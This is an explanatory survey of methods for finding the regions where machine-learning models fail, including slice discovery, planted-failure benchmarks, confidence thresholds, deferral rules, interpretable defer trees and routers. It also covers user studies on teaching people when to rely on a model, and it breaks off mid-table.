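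The curve doesn't show how much a better set of rules could have covered. Suppose the other 8,800 images include 100 that show a cyclist half hidden behind a van, and the model gets 40 of them wrong, an error rate as high as the one for night and rain. These 100 images raise the error rate across all 8,800 only from 5.1% to 5.5%, so an overseer couldn't tell from that rate that the model often fails on them.

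### How much named groups cover

Stringham and colleagues measured what share of a language model's errors fall into groups that already have names. They used MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems sorted by 49 educational standards, and looked for standards on which a model got at least a third of its answers wrong. GPT-4o had one such standard, which accounted for 11.2% of its errors, while the older GPT-3.5-turbo had five, which together accounted for 37.6%.

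If every standard has about 100 problems, the lift is roughly 5.5 for GPT-4o's one standard and 3.7 for GPT-3.5-turbo's five. These would be good rules, but they leave out 89% of GPT-4o's errors and 62% of GPT-3.5-turbo's. The counts also exclude the standard with 0% accuracy, which an overseer would need to hear about first.

A fixed error-rate threshold tends to cover less as models improve, because fewer groups exceed it. Stringham and colleagues note that finding the rare failures of an accurate model may require a lower threshold.

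High coverage can be useless too. On the mathematics part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, all five subjects met the threshold for GPT-3.5-turbo, so they included 100% of its errors but also 100% of the questions. The lift is therefore 1, and the rule amounts to "do not use the model for mathematics". On the health part, two subjects included 36.7% of the errors.

Low coverage doesn't prove that the remaining errors have no pattern, because the labels may divide the problems in the wrong way. For example, if a model often made mistakes on problems with long numbers, whatever the standard, grouping the problems by standard would hide that pattern.

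### Finding the known groups without their labels

Stringham and colleagues then tested whether software could describe the same groups without seeing the labels. For each known group, a language model scored the closest description from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match), and the researchers averaged the scores. A human judge's scores differed from the model's by 0.05 on average. The table gives each method's best average, with or without access to the tested model's written reasoning.

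| Method | How it works | MathCAMPS | MMLU mathematics | MMLU health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | GPT-4o reads all the failed questions and describes what they share | 3.92 | 4.47 | 3.50 |
| D5 | GPT-4o contrasts failed questions with solved ones | 3.43 | 2.93 | 2.83 |
| IntegrAI | Clusters embeddings and refines each description with counterexamples | 3.25 | 3.07 | 2.83 |
| Mapper Graphs | Merges overlapping clusters to raise error ratio × error coverage | 3.67 | 4.53 | 1.83 |

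The researchers read some of the descriptions and found that those scoring 4 usually had enough detail, while those scoring 3 often left out something important. Direct prompting came close to a 4 on MathCAMPS, but IntegrAI never did. Embeddings as such aren't the problem, since Mapper Graphs also uses them and had the highest score in the table.

However, the high scores on MMLU mathematics are less impressive than they look. Every subject there counted as a failure, so a method could do well by listing the exam's subjects without learning anything about where the model fails. The scoring also favours long lists, because it counts only the closest description and doesn't penalise wrong ones.

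A single large failure was no easier to find than several. Direct prompting scored 3.00 on GPT-4o's one weak standard without GPT-4o's reasoning, and 3.67 with it.

### Planting failures to see whether a search finds them

Johnson and colleagues point out that nobody usually has a full list of the groups on which a model does badly. A method can therefore recover every known group and still miss others, so researchers build models that fail in a way they have chosen.

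Eyuboglu and colleagues, who developed Domino, selected photographs of celebrities so that people with glasses usually wore a tie, and trained a model to detect ties. The model correctly classified 99.1% of people without a tie, but only 51.9% of those who wore glasses. Domino then produced a group whose top ten images all showed people with glasses and no tie.

For the full test, Eyuboglu and colleagues planted three kinds of failure:

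- a subclass that made up only 1% to 10% of its class
- a misleading correlation, like the one between glasses and ties
- a subclass in which 1% to 30% of the labels were wrong

The test of Domino included a model only if its accuracy on the planted group was more than ten points lower than on the rest of the data. This left 1,235 cases, of which 984 used everyday photographs, 221 chest X-rays and 30 brain recordings. Domino identified 36% of the planted failures, and no earlier method identified more than 23%.

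The 36% is based on the ten images that Domino places most firmly in its best-matching group. A failure counts as identified if enough of the ten belong to it, but the paper doesn't give the cutoff. A group could meet that cutoff and still leave out most of the images on which the model fails.

The paper also reports that Domino gave the exact name of the failure in 35% of cases, but this figure covers only everyday photographs. The right name or a synonym ranked first among thousands of candidate phrases for 34.7% of rare subclasses, 41.0% of misleading correlations and 39.0% of groups with wrong labels. It ranked in the top ten for 49% to 57%, depending on the type of failure. None of these figures measures how often Domino both found a failure and named it.

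Misleading correlations made up 706 of the 1,235 cases, and some of these could be found without clustering. In everyday photographs, sorting the images by correct answer and model answer worked better on these correlations than Domino's mixture model did. In the tie example, most of the false alarms are probably people with glasses, so listing the false alarms is enough to find the group.

Plumb and colleagues point out that such tests plant only one failure per model, which may make the methods look better than they are. They wanted to know every failure a model had, so they generated simple images of coloured shapes and trained models to detect squares. They gave wrong labels to all training images of certain kinds, such as those with both a square and a circle. The models were almost always wrong on images of the mislabelled kinds and correct on about 99% of other images.

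Plumb and colleagues planted one to three failures in each of 100 models and let each search method return up to ten groups of images. A group counted towards a failure only if at least 80% of its images belonged to that failure. The failure counted as found if those groups together covered at least 80% of its images. The researchers then repeated the test on everyday photographs, with failures such as "elephants with people", and lowered both thresholds to 50%.

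| Method | Planted failures found, shapes | False groups, shapes | Planted failures found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |

Even with the easier thresholds, the best method missed half of the failures in photographs. All four methods found a smaller share of the failures when a model had more of them, and most did worse on narrowly defined failures. Spotlight and Domino swapped ranks between the tests, partly because Domino uses CLIP, which suits photographs better than drawings of shapes. PlaneSpot is Plumb and colleagues' own method. Wang and colleagues later reported that InfEmbed beat earlier methods on the shapes test.

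### Why natural failures may be harder to find

The planted failures in the shapes test were far more severe than most real ones. The software can find a failure more easily when the model gets almost every image of some kind wrong. The road-camera model gets 60% of rainy night images right, so its errors there are mixed with correct answers and are harder to find.

These failures have names from the start, as did the weak skills that Zeng and colleagues planted to test EvalTree, but a natural failure may not have a name yet.

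Some models don't learn the failures that researchers try to plant in them, and researchers leave those models out of the test. Only 65 of Plumb and colleagues' 90 photograph models learned all their intended failures, and models meant to have several tended to miss the narrow ones. The test therefore contained too many broad failures, which are easier to find. The researchers also chose each method's settings using other models whose failures they knew, which an overseer can't do.

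The tests may be too strict in one respect, because a trained model can have natural failures besides the planted one, and a method gets no credit for finding those. Eyuboglu and colleagues give this as one reason Domino scored lower on trained models than on simulated ones, whose other errors they had scattered at random. Plumb and colleagues leave open whether failures planted with wrong labels differ from natural ones. Overall, 36% and 48% probably overestimate the share of natural failures these methods would find, but nobody has measured that share directly.

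### Errors that change from one try to the next

Some errors don't belong to any region. If a language model answers a question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next, nothing in the question explains the difference. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of getting each of 1,000 questions wrong. If it takes the test twice, it will get about 50 questions wrong each time but only two or three wrong both times, so any pattern in the first 50 errors would be due to chance.

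Humanity's First Exam, a benchmark by Kelly and colleagues, measures how consistently models answer easy questions. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, the 544 questions form 136 families of four, each with one original question and three variations in wording, objects or layout. The five best models were about 97% right on a single try and solved every family when allowed several tries, but on average they were right on every try and every variation for only 85.8% of the families.

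In the other 14% of families, the model can do the task but sometimes fails. A description such as "counting objects in a picture" can still be useful if errors are more common on that task. It gives the overseer an error rate, but it can't identify which answers will be wrong.

The errors don't seem purely random, though. If passing a family takes 16 correct answers (four tries at four questions) and each answer independently has a 97% chance of being right, a model would pass only 61% of the families. The actual pass rate is much higher, so the errors must cluster in certain families, and descriptions could cover some of them. The exam may also make models look less consistent than they are in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four tries.

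An overseer can seldom tell which wording of a question will cause an error. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found that rewording MMLU questions lowered the accuracy of six models by 7.0 percentage points on average, and by 19.8 points in both law and ethics. The paper takes this as evidence that the models partly recognise the published questions. If so, a published test underestimates how often the models will get people's own questions on the same topic wrong, and a topic can be left off the list of weaknesses because the models recognised its test questions.

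### Why no search can promise to find the worst region

Checking one attribute at a time can miss a serious problem. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a classifier that accepts all black men and white women and rejects everyone else. If the four groups are equally common, it accepts half of each gender and half of each race. Checking gender and race separately would therefore show no disparity, even though the classifier rejects every black woman and every white man. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that, in practice, models adjusted to be fair to each group often remain unfair to combinations of groups.

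Checking every combination would reveal such a gap but soon becomes impractical. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as weak agnostic learning, a standard problem in machine learning theory where software must find a rule that predicts a yes-or-no label better than chance, even if no available rule fits the data exactly. The two problems are closely related because a rule that picks out a region with many errors also predicts errors better than chance.

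Agnostic learning is hard in the worst case, even for rules that only join conditions with "and", such as "night and rain". So we shouldn't expect a fast method that is guaranteed to find a bad region whenever one exists. The proof covers the rate of positive answers and the rate of false positives, but the same difficulty applies to error rates, because if the correct answer is always "no", every positive answer is an error.

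More data would not remove this obstacle. By Kearns and colleagues' estimate, going from 20 yes-or-no attributes to 40 only doubles the amount of data needed. But if any subset of the attributes can define a group, the number of groups rises from about a million to about a trillion.

The result matters less for small tables. SliceLine and DivExplorer can search an ordinary table completely in seconds, within their limits on rule length or group size. For larger problems, Kearns and colleagues suggest using ordinary learning methods as shortcuts, and they successfully used simple regression this way on crime data with 18 protected attributes. Anyone can confirm a bad region found by a shortcut by counting the errors in it, but a bad region may still exist when the shortcut finds none.

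A search must also limit what counts as a group. Kearns and colleagues note that any imperfect classifier could be called unfair to exactly the people it misclassified. That group has 100% error coverage and a 100% error rate, but only someone who already knew the errors could identify it.

### What it means when a region is not on the list

An overseer may assume that a list of error regions is complete and trust the model everywhere else. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like Domino could give people this false sense of security. The search may have overlooked other kinds of input on which the model fails. Stringham and colleagues point out that no search can find a failure that has no examples in the data.

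To show that a region is safe, someone has to count the model's errors there. For example, a search that requires at least 100 images per rule leaves out the 80 road-camera images that show snow, however many the model gets wrong. If the model got all 80 right, the operator could be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3.7%. If there were only five snow images and the model got them all right, that upper limit would be 45%.

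A list of error regions would be more useful with a second list of the kinds of image on which the model did well, including the number of cases tested for each. If snow appears on neither list, the operator knows that the model's error rate on snowy images is still unknown.

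## Turning a description into a rule for handing cases over

An overseer who trusts a description can use it as a deferral rule, handing every matching case to a person or another model. A high error rate on those cases isn't enough to justify the rule, because the person or other model also makes errors and handing cases over takes time or money.

### When a handover is worthwhile

Take a region with n cases. The model gets a share m of them wrong, the alternative would get a share a wrong, and each handover costs as much as c errors. Leaving the cases with the model costs n × m, and handing them over costs n × a + n × c. Handing over is cheaper if:

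m − a > c

Handing over the cases in a region is worthwhile only if the model's error rate there exceeds the alternative's by more than the cost of the handover. If some errors matter more than others, as a missed pedestrian matters more than a false alarm, the average harm per case can replace the error rates.

For night and rain, m is 40%. A person who errs on 10% of the 600 images makes 60 errors where the model made 240, so the handover prevents 180 errors. The total falls from 800 errors to 620, and the overall error rate from 8% to 6.2%. Preventing each error takes 600 / 180 = 3.3 reviews, so the handover is worthwhile if a review costs less than 0.3 times as much as an error. If a review costs $1, an error has to cost more than $3.33 for the handover to be worthwhile.

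But people may also find these images hard, since rain and darkness hide pedestrians from them too.

| Person's error rate on rainy nights | Errors saved | Overall error rate | Reviews per error saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 180 | 6.2% | 3.3 |
| 25% | 90 | 7.1% | 6.7 |
| 35% | 30 | 7.7% | 20 |
| 45% | −30 | 8.3% | No errors saved |

The operator should use reviewers' error rate on rainy night images, not their average over all images. To measure it, the operator should give them a sample of rainy night images with known answers, without showing them the model's answers, and count their errors. If they got 10 out of 100 wrong, their true error rate would probably be between 5% and 18%, and even 18% would be 22 points below the model's.

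Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) give a medical example in *Predict Responsibly*. A model for detecting melanoma, a skin cancer, is very inaccurate on melanomas without pigment. It may still be better to keep the model's answer in those cases than to pass them to a doctor, if the doctor is even worse at recognising them.

The condition also rules out some weaker regions. The model gets 10% of foggy images wrong, so handing them to a person who also gets 10% wrong doesn't reduce the number of errors. The model gets 20% of low-sun images wrong. If the same person gets 10% of those wrong, handing over 200 of them avoids 20 errors, or one for every ten images reviewed.

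A handover can be less useful in practice than these figures imply, for two reasons. First, the membership test for night and rain is imperfect. It flagged 1,010 images, of which the model got 244 wrong. A person who errs on 10% of those images would prevent 143 errors at 7.1 reviews each, about twice as many reviews as with a perfect test. Second, rainy night images arrive together, so the reviewers' whole workload would fall on rainy nights, and people in a hurry may not keep to an error rate of 10%.

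An overseer may have a fixed number of reviewers instead of a price per review. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (Schwartz, Berton and van Erven, 2026) covers both situations. With a price, the overseer can apply the condition to each region separately. With a limit, reviewing one region leaves fewer reviews for the others, so choosing the best set is a knapsack problem, like packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited size. If the road-camera operator can review only 200 images, all the low-sun images fit within the limit and reviewing them would save 20 errors, while reviewing a random 200 of the rainy night images would save 60. It can therefore be better to hand over part of a bad region than all of a milder one.

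The condition also affects where to search. If the alternative is about equally accurate everywhere, handing cases over helps most where the model errs most, so searching for the model's errors is enough. Otherwise, the search should target cases that the model gets wrong and the alternative gets right. Schwartz and colleagues compared trees built with and without information about the alternative's accuracy. On 15 real datasets, the methods' average scores were within 0.6 percentage points of each other. The information helped on an artificial dataset where they had made the alternative's accuracy uneven. People's accuracy is probably uneven too, and IntegrAI takes account of this by looking for regions where relying on the model more or less would reduce the errors of the person and model together.

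### Confidence thresholds

A confidence threshold doesn't require a description of where the model fails. The system hands over every case whose confidence score is below a set value and lets the model answer the rest. Madras and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to the general condition when the alternative performs equally well on every case. Only the model's chance of error then matters, and the score serves as a proxy for it.

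Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested how well the score does this for different groups. They used five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text in which some feature misleads the model. For example, X-rays of patients with fluid around the lung often show a chest tube or other device, so a model can learn to look for the device. They grouped the cases by correct answer and misleading feature, so patients with fluid but no device formed one group.

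Raising the threshold improved average accuracy on all five datasets but did much less for the worst group. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the models were 65% accurate on the worst group and 77% on the next worst when they answered every case. When they answered only the half of cases where their confidence was highest, these figures rose to 75% and 95%, so the gap grew from 12 points to 20. When the task was to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities, the worst group's accuracy fell as the threshold rose. On the other three datasets it sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

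This happened because the worst groups contained a disproportionate number of confident errors. Jones and colleagues compared each model with a hypothetical system that kept the same numbers of right and wrong answers but picked them at random, ignoring the groups. Even this system would have been better for the worst group. Training the models to do equally well on all groups largely solved the problem, but that requires group labels and access to training, which an overseer rarely has.

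A region rule can catch confident errors because it hands over every case in a group, whatever the model's confidence score. But these groups are defined partly by the correct answer, which the overseer doesn't know. If the model fails on X-rays that show fluid but no device, a hospital can't hand over only those, because it doesn't yet know which ones show fluid. It could hand over every X-ray without a device, but it would have to count the model's errors on that larger set before deciding.

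Later papers raise the opposite concern, that a threshold hands over too many cases from some groups. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) explains that models are less confident about small groups because they have less data on them. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that handing over more of these groups' cases can widen existing gaps. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examined three models that predict whether a pupil will answer a question correctly, and found that the share of cases handed over differed little by gender but rose with age. With a threshold meant to hand over 20% of cases, the actual share was 19–22% for each gender category, but it rose from 15–18% in school years 5 to 8 to 22–29% in years 9 to 11.

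An even handover rate doesn't rule out the problem that Jones and colleagues found, because the answers the system keeps could still be wrong more often for one group. *The Margin Knows the Background* therefore reports both the share of answers accepted and the error rate among them. (Papers on thresholds call the accepted share "coverage", which is unrelated to error coverage.)

### Learned deferral and assessors

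In learned deferral, software learns from past cases who should answer. For each case, it needs the correct answer and the alternative's answer. Training minimises:

model's errors on the cases it keeps + alternative's errors on the rest + c × number of cases handed over

This can account for a reviewer's strengths and weaknesses without anyone having to describe them. Madras and colleagues found that it made the whole system more accurate or fairer even when the reviewer was inconsistent or biased. But they had to simulate the reviewers because real decisions are hard to obtain. They suggest pooling the decisions of many people, who tend to share some habits, but a policy learned this way may not suit a reviewer with unusual strengths. A nurse or camera operator also can't tell which cases to expect by looking at a neural network.

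An overseer can also use an assessor to predict whether the model will succeed on a case. Like a region rule, an assessor works before the model runs. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) tested every pairing of 41 language models with 12 assessors, 492 in all. Each assessor combined one of four ways of turning a question into numbers with one of three standard classifiers. The assessors learned from the models' results on part of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam.

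Most of the assessors did little better than guessing on new questions from the same exam, and some did worse. The best had an AUC of about 0.7. When errors had to stay below 20%, the best pairs could accept a good share of the questions. The share dropped sharply at a 10% limit, and at limits stricter than 5% it was close to zero for every pair. Results were worse on another benchmark, where different pairs did best.

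The most accurate language model tested, a 2024 version of GPT-4o, answered about 75% of the questions correctly, so the accepted shares would be larger for current models. The low AUCs are harder to dismiss. Better inputs may raise them, since the demand ratings by Zhou and colleagues did better on different models and questions.

*PredictaBoard* also points out that a driving system that fails predictably at night can be safer than one that is better on average but fails at random, which affects which model to buy. Suppose a rival road-camera model made 650 errors, spread evenly over all kinds of image. Its error rate would be 6.5% everywhere, so handing any group of images to a person who errs on 10% would add errors. The current model makes 800 errors, but handing over the rainy-night images reduces the total to 620. The operator would have to decide whether 30 fewer errors are worth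 600 reviews.

### Policies that people can read

Some researchers build a handover policy that people can read, which also lets outsiders check whether it is fair. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns that an institution could use a model's uncertainty as a pretext for not serving people it would prefer to avoid. A written rule would make such a pretext harder to hide.

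**Defer trees.** *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (Heile, Seltzer and colleagues, 2026) uses a decision tree in which each leaf either answers or hands the case over. Training minimises the number of errors plus a penalty for each case handed over and each split. In the multistage version, cases handed over by the first tree go to another small tree, and only those that no tree answers go to a black box, a model too complex to read. The black box is usually XGBoost, which combines many trees.

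When the multistage trees could hand over at most a quarter of the cases, average accuracy over 17 datasets was 87.5%, compared with 87.9% for XGBoost answering everything. A single tree that never handed over any cases was 1.8 points behind XGBoost. The worst result was on the Rl dataset, where the multistage trees scored 79.7% and XGBoost 82.8%. In a wider test on 25 datasets, the trees had to hand over about 40% of the cases to come within two points of XGBoost on every dataset. On four datasets where a single tree did much worse than a black box, the multistage trees beat a simple confidence threshold at the same handover rates.

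Heile and colleagues found that training such policies can go wrong when the black box overfits its training data. The tree then hands over cases that the black box only seems to handle well. On new data, the black box's error rate on these cases can be more than ten times the tree's error rate on the cases it keeps. The error rates of both the model and the alternative should therefore be measured on held-out data.

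**Partially interpretable trees.** The trees by Schwartz and colleagues work similarly. Their simplest method trains an ordinary tree, then applies the deferral condition to each leaf. Over 15 datasets, their exact search averaged 86.1% accuracy when the tree had to answer at least a quarter of the cases itself, and 84.1% when it had to answer three quarters.

They also tried a tree on a task with 200 bird species. The tree used 112 concepts, such as bill shape, and handed the harder images to a network that works from the pixels. The combination was as accurate as a standard concept bottleneck model, whose last stage is a network with about 60,000 parameters. Only the 57% of images that the tree classified itself got a complete explanation, which is the tree's path to the answer. Any image with the same concepts along that path gets the same answer.

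Both kinds of tree mark where a simple model should hand over to a complex one, so they don't show an overseer where the complex model fails. To use this kind of tree for the road cameras, the operator would have to replace the simple model with the existing model, and the complex model with a person. Each leaf would then be labelled "use the model" or "ask a person". The training method needs the fallback's answer for every training case, so people would have to label all the training images without knowing the correct answers.

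*Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) lets a model hand over single concepts to a person, as well as the final answer. For one picture of a sparrow, the model handed over five of the 112 concepts. Several concerned parts of the bird that were hard to see, such as underparts behind blades of grass. The person's answers corrected what would otherwise have been a wrong species prediction. Judging the underparts takes a reviewer less time than identifying the bird, but the method penalizes both handovers equally.

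On everyday photographs, the concept model was 98.4% accurate when getting help carried no penalty, and a black box that could hand over only the final answer was 94.7% accurate. At the highest penalty, the concept model scored 82.9% and the black box 87.8%. The zero-penalty result favors the concept model because a simulated person who was never wrong could answer unlimited questions about concepts. When the simulated people made mistakes about bird concepts, asking about concepts gave no advantage.

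**Routing between language models.** A router sends each request to one of several language models. *Routesplain* (Štorek, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) presents a router for programming tasks. It first predicts readable properties of the request, such as its programming language, required libraries and complexity, then chooses among 16 models using only those properties. In a comparison with a black-box router at 20 different weightings of cost, the black box was significantly more accurate at three and Routesplain at one.

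Mistakes in predicting complexity lowered the router's accuracy most. Supplying the true complexity raised accuracy from 62.3% to 66.3%. But complexity here means the share of the tested models that failed the request, so its true value already reveals part of the result. An overseer can't know that share before the models try the request, though they can see other features, such as whether it concerns Rust.

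*Routing Without Embeddings* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a router that chooses a model for each request using 128 regular expressions, which are search patterns for text. One pattern could, for example, count the digits in a request. A language model wrote the patterns to imitate features found by a sparse autoencoder. The router averaged 76.43% accuracy on four benchmarks, compared with 76.41% for the best router based on embeddings and 73.5% for always using the best single model. It took 2.2 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

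A person can read each pattern but not the policy, because the policy combines the 128 numbers with an ensemble of many decision trees, which nobody could condense into a short instruction. The patterns also describe surface features of the text, such as punctuation and capital letters, so an overseer might not learn much about what is difficult for a model even from a rule that used only a few of them.

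| Policy | Accuracy compared with a black box | What readability cost |
|---|---|---|
| Multistage defer trees | 87.5% against 87.9%, with at most 25% handed over | 0.4 points on average, up to 3.1 |
| Partially interpretable tree, birds | Equal to a concept model with an unreadable last stage | No full explanation for 43% of images |
| Deferring concept bottleneck | 98.4% against 94.7% with free help, 82.9% against 87.8% at the highest price | 4.9 points when help is expensive |
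| Routesplain | No significant difference at 16 of 20 cost settings | Little or nothing, but it needs labelled properties |
| Regular expressions | 76.43% against 76.41% | Nothing, but only the inputs are readable |

Readability therefore came with little loss of performance in most of these tests. The concept model is the main exception, probably because its 16 concepts can't distinguish some classes, such as deer and cats.

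### Combining a rule with a score

A region rule treats all rainy night images alike, and a threshold treats all images with the same score alike. To combine them, the overseer can count the errors at each level of the score separately inside and outside the region. Suppose the road-camera model gives these results:

| Confidence score | Errors on rainy nights | Errors on other images | Errors on all images |
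|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | 75 of 150 (50%) | 315 of 900 (35%) | 390 of 1,050 (37%) |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 60 of 150 (40%) | 135 of 1,500 (9%) | 195 of 1,650 (12%) |
| Above 0.9 | 105 of 300 (35%) | 110 of 7,000 (1.6%) | 215 of 7,300 (2.9%) |

On rainy nights, more than a third of the answers with a score above 0.9 are wrong, even though answers with such scores look safe overall. If a person errs on 10% of images of every kind, and a review is counted as a tenth as bad as an error, handing a case over is worthwhile wherever the model's error rate is above 20%. Under this rule, a person reviews all rainy night images, and other images only if they score below 0.7.

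| Policy | Reviews | Errors left | Reviews per error saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night and rain | 600 | 620 | 3.3 |
| Score below 0.7 | 1,050 | 515 | 3.7 |
| Either of these | 1,500 | 395 | 3.7 |
| The 1,500 lowest scores | 1,500 | about 507 | 5.1 |

With 1,500 reviews, the combined policy leaves about 112 fewer errors than the score alone. The rule catches confident errors on rainy nights, and the score catches errors that no description covers. The score helps less among the rainy night images in this example. If the operator could review only 300 of them, choosing those with the lowest scores would prevent 105 errors, compared with 90 for a random choice.

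If images with the same score had the same error rate inside and outside the region, adding the rule wouldn't improve the choice of which answers to check, because the score would already account for the region's risk. An overseer can test whether the error rates differ by making a table like the one above from held-out data. Even if they don't differ, the rule would still be useful for planning and for keeping images away from the model.

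Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, built a system that combines rules and scores in this way, although its rules look for unfair treatment, not errors. The software searches for readable subgroups that seem to be at a disadvantage, such as black people with a master's degree whom the model predicts to have a low income. For a person in such a subgroup, it then checks how similar people from favoured and other groups fared. If the prediction still looks unfair, the software flags it. Flagged and unflagged predictions have separate confidence thresholds:

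- The system keeps an unflagged prediction if its confidence is high and hands it over if it is low.
- It hands over a flagged prediction if its confidence is high, and reverses it if it is low.

A reviewer who receives a flagged case also sees the rule and the comparison behind it, which a score alone doesn't show. The reversals are harder to justify. Lenders et al. reason that a prediction that is both unfair and uncertain is probably wrong, but reversing yes-or-no answers reduces errors only if more than half of them are wrong. Half of the road-camera model's 150 rainy-night answers with a score below 0.7 are wrong, so reversing them all would correct 75 errors and create 75 new ones.

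## Teaching people when not to rely on the model

An automatic handover needs software that checks every case before anyone uses the model's answer. Often no such software exists, and users have to decide on the spot whether to believe the model, as when a driver gets a warning from a camera system or a student gets an answer from a chatbot. A description of an error region can help these users only if they learn it, recognise a case that matches it, and then do something better than accept the answer.

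### Letting people work out the regions

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, taught people with examples and asked them for their own descriptions of the regions. For each question about a Wikipedia passage, people could give their own answer or let an AI answer, without seeing its answer first. The researchers sorted the questions into 11 topics, such as music and soccer, and simulated an AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others.

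Fifty crowdworkers took nine lessons. In each one, they answered a question and then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer. They also saw two contrasting questions that marked the limits of the region, and the ten words that best characterised it. Finally, they wrote a rule about when to trust the AI. Their rules stayed on screen during a test of 15 new questions.

The right rule always had the form "the AI is good at this topic" or "the AI is bad at this topic", but only 25 of the 50 people found it. Fourteen wrote about the type of question or named a topic that was too broad or too narrow, such as "AI is good at people" when the topic was musicians. The other 11 wrote something irrelevant. Real models should be harder to describe, because they are rarely right on every question about one topic and wrong on every question about another.

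People who wrote the right rules scored 62.8 out of 100 on the test, and the others scored 53.5. The rules may not have caused the difference, since careful people may both write better rules and answer more questions correctly. How they used the button also suggests that the rules made little difference. The AI was right on 7 of the 15 questions, so pressing the button at random would give a right answer 47% of the time. When people with the right rules pressed it, they got a right answer 53% of the time. Their advantage came mostly from the questions they answered themselves.

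The taught group as a whole scored 58.2, compared with 57.6 for 50 people who had no lessons. But the untaught group had an advantage, because they could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

### Choosing what to teach

Since half the people had failed to describe the regions, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, gave that job to software. Their method, IntegrAI, doesn't simply look for error regions. It looks for regions where people should change their habit of accepting or ignoring the model's answers. For this it needs to know, for each case, whether the model is right, whether a person working alone would be right, and whether people tend to accept the model's answer. The value of teaching a region is:

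gain = errors if people keep their habit − errors if they follow the lesson

A road-camera operator might make 60 errors on the rainy night images, where the model makes 240. If the operator usually accepts the model's answers there, a lesson to ignore them has a gain of 180. If the operator already ignores them, the gain is zero and IntegrAI would leave the region out, even though the model's error rate there is 40%.

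The lesson can also be to rely on the model more. The model gets 10% of the 400 foggy images wrong. If the operator gets 25% of them wrong and usually ignores the model, "use the model in fog" would prevent 60 errors.

IntegrAI defines a region by a centre and a radius in a space that combines the embedding of each case with the model's answer. The software can give some dimensions more weight than others. It searches for the region with the largest gain, subject to three constraints:

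- The region must contain at least a minimum and at most a maximum share of all cases. In the researchers' tests, the minimum was 1% and the maximum was 20% or 50%.
- A set share of the cases in the region, 80% in one test, must have the same best decision ("use the model" or "ignore it").
- Following the lesson must prevent a minimum number of errors, which was two in the tests.

The second constraint is strict for lessons that tell people to use the model, because the paper counts "use the model" as the best decision only when the model is right and the person is wrong. At a threshold of 80%, people working alone would have to be wrong on at least four fifths of the cases in the region.

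The software adds regions one at a time. If a case falls into several regions, the majority lesson applies. Outside all regions, people keep their habit.

A language model then describes each region. It reads captions of 15 random cases from inside the region and five from outside, and writes a sentence meant to distinguish them. The software embeds this sentence and finds two counterexamples: the outside case most similar to the sentence and the inside case least similar to it. It adds both to the lists, and the language model writes a new description. This process can repeat for several rounds.

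In the paper's example, the region contains images of highways at night with no cars. The first description covered highways at night in various weather but didn't say that there were no cars, because captions mention only what is in the picture. The software then found a caption outside the region that described a city street at night with many cars. After two rounds, the description mentioned an "uncongested highway".

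The evidence for the rewriting is weak. In a test on groups of photographs that shared an object, the average similarity between the description and the object's name was 65.1 without outside examples, 67.0 with them, and 68.0 after ten rounds of rewriting. The standard errors were about 3, so these differences could be due to chance. An older method that also used a language model scored 44.1.

### Testing the regions without real learners

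Mozannar and colleagues first calculated how many errors a person and a model would make together if the person followed every lesson exactly. The table gives the error rates with up to ten regions, averaged over five random splits of the data, with standard errors.

| Method | Road images | Exam questions | Sentiment of texts | Everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntegrAI | 17.8% ± 0.2 | 45.3% ± 0.3 | 20.2% ± 0.3 | 22.6% ± 0.4 |
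| Domino | 18.9% ± 0.4 | 48.1% ± 0.2 | 20.0% ± 0.2 | 22.7% ± 0.4 |
| K-means | 19.0% ± 0.5 | 45.3% ± 0.3 | 20.0% ± 0.2 | 23.2% ± 0.1 |

IntegrAI beat both other methods by about one percentage point on road images. On exam questions it beat Domino but tied with k-means, and the differences on the other two datasets were small.

This test leaves out most of what makes IntegrAI different. In three of the four datasets, the people were simulated and made errors at random, so no kind of case was especially hard for them. Their habit was also random, and the researchers switched off the requirement that most cases in a region have the same best decision.

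### Teaching real people

In the first user study, crowdworkers had to say whether a blurred road image contained a traffic light. To learn people's habits, the researchers recorded how 25 participants answered with and without the model. This gave them data on 400 images, which they used to train software to predict people's answers and habits on the rest.

IntegrAI found ten regions, and each became a lesson. The learner saw one image from the region along with the model's answer, judged the image, and then found out whether they and the model were right. Next they saw a description of the region, advice to use or ignore the model, the human and model accuracy there, and a gallery of other images from the region. At the end, they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

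The second study used multiple-choice exam questions, GPT-3.5 and seven lessons. Each group in both studies had 50 people, who answered 20 image questions or 15 exam questions in each condition. Some also saw recommendations during the test on whether to use the model's answer for the current case. The table gives average accuracy with standard errors.

| Condition | Road images | Exam questions |
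|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 79.0% ± 0.7 | 72.9% ± 0.6 |
| Person alone | 78.5% ± 1.7 | 52.8% ± 2.2 |
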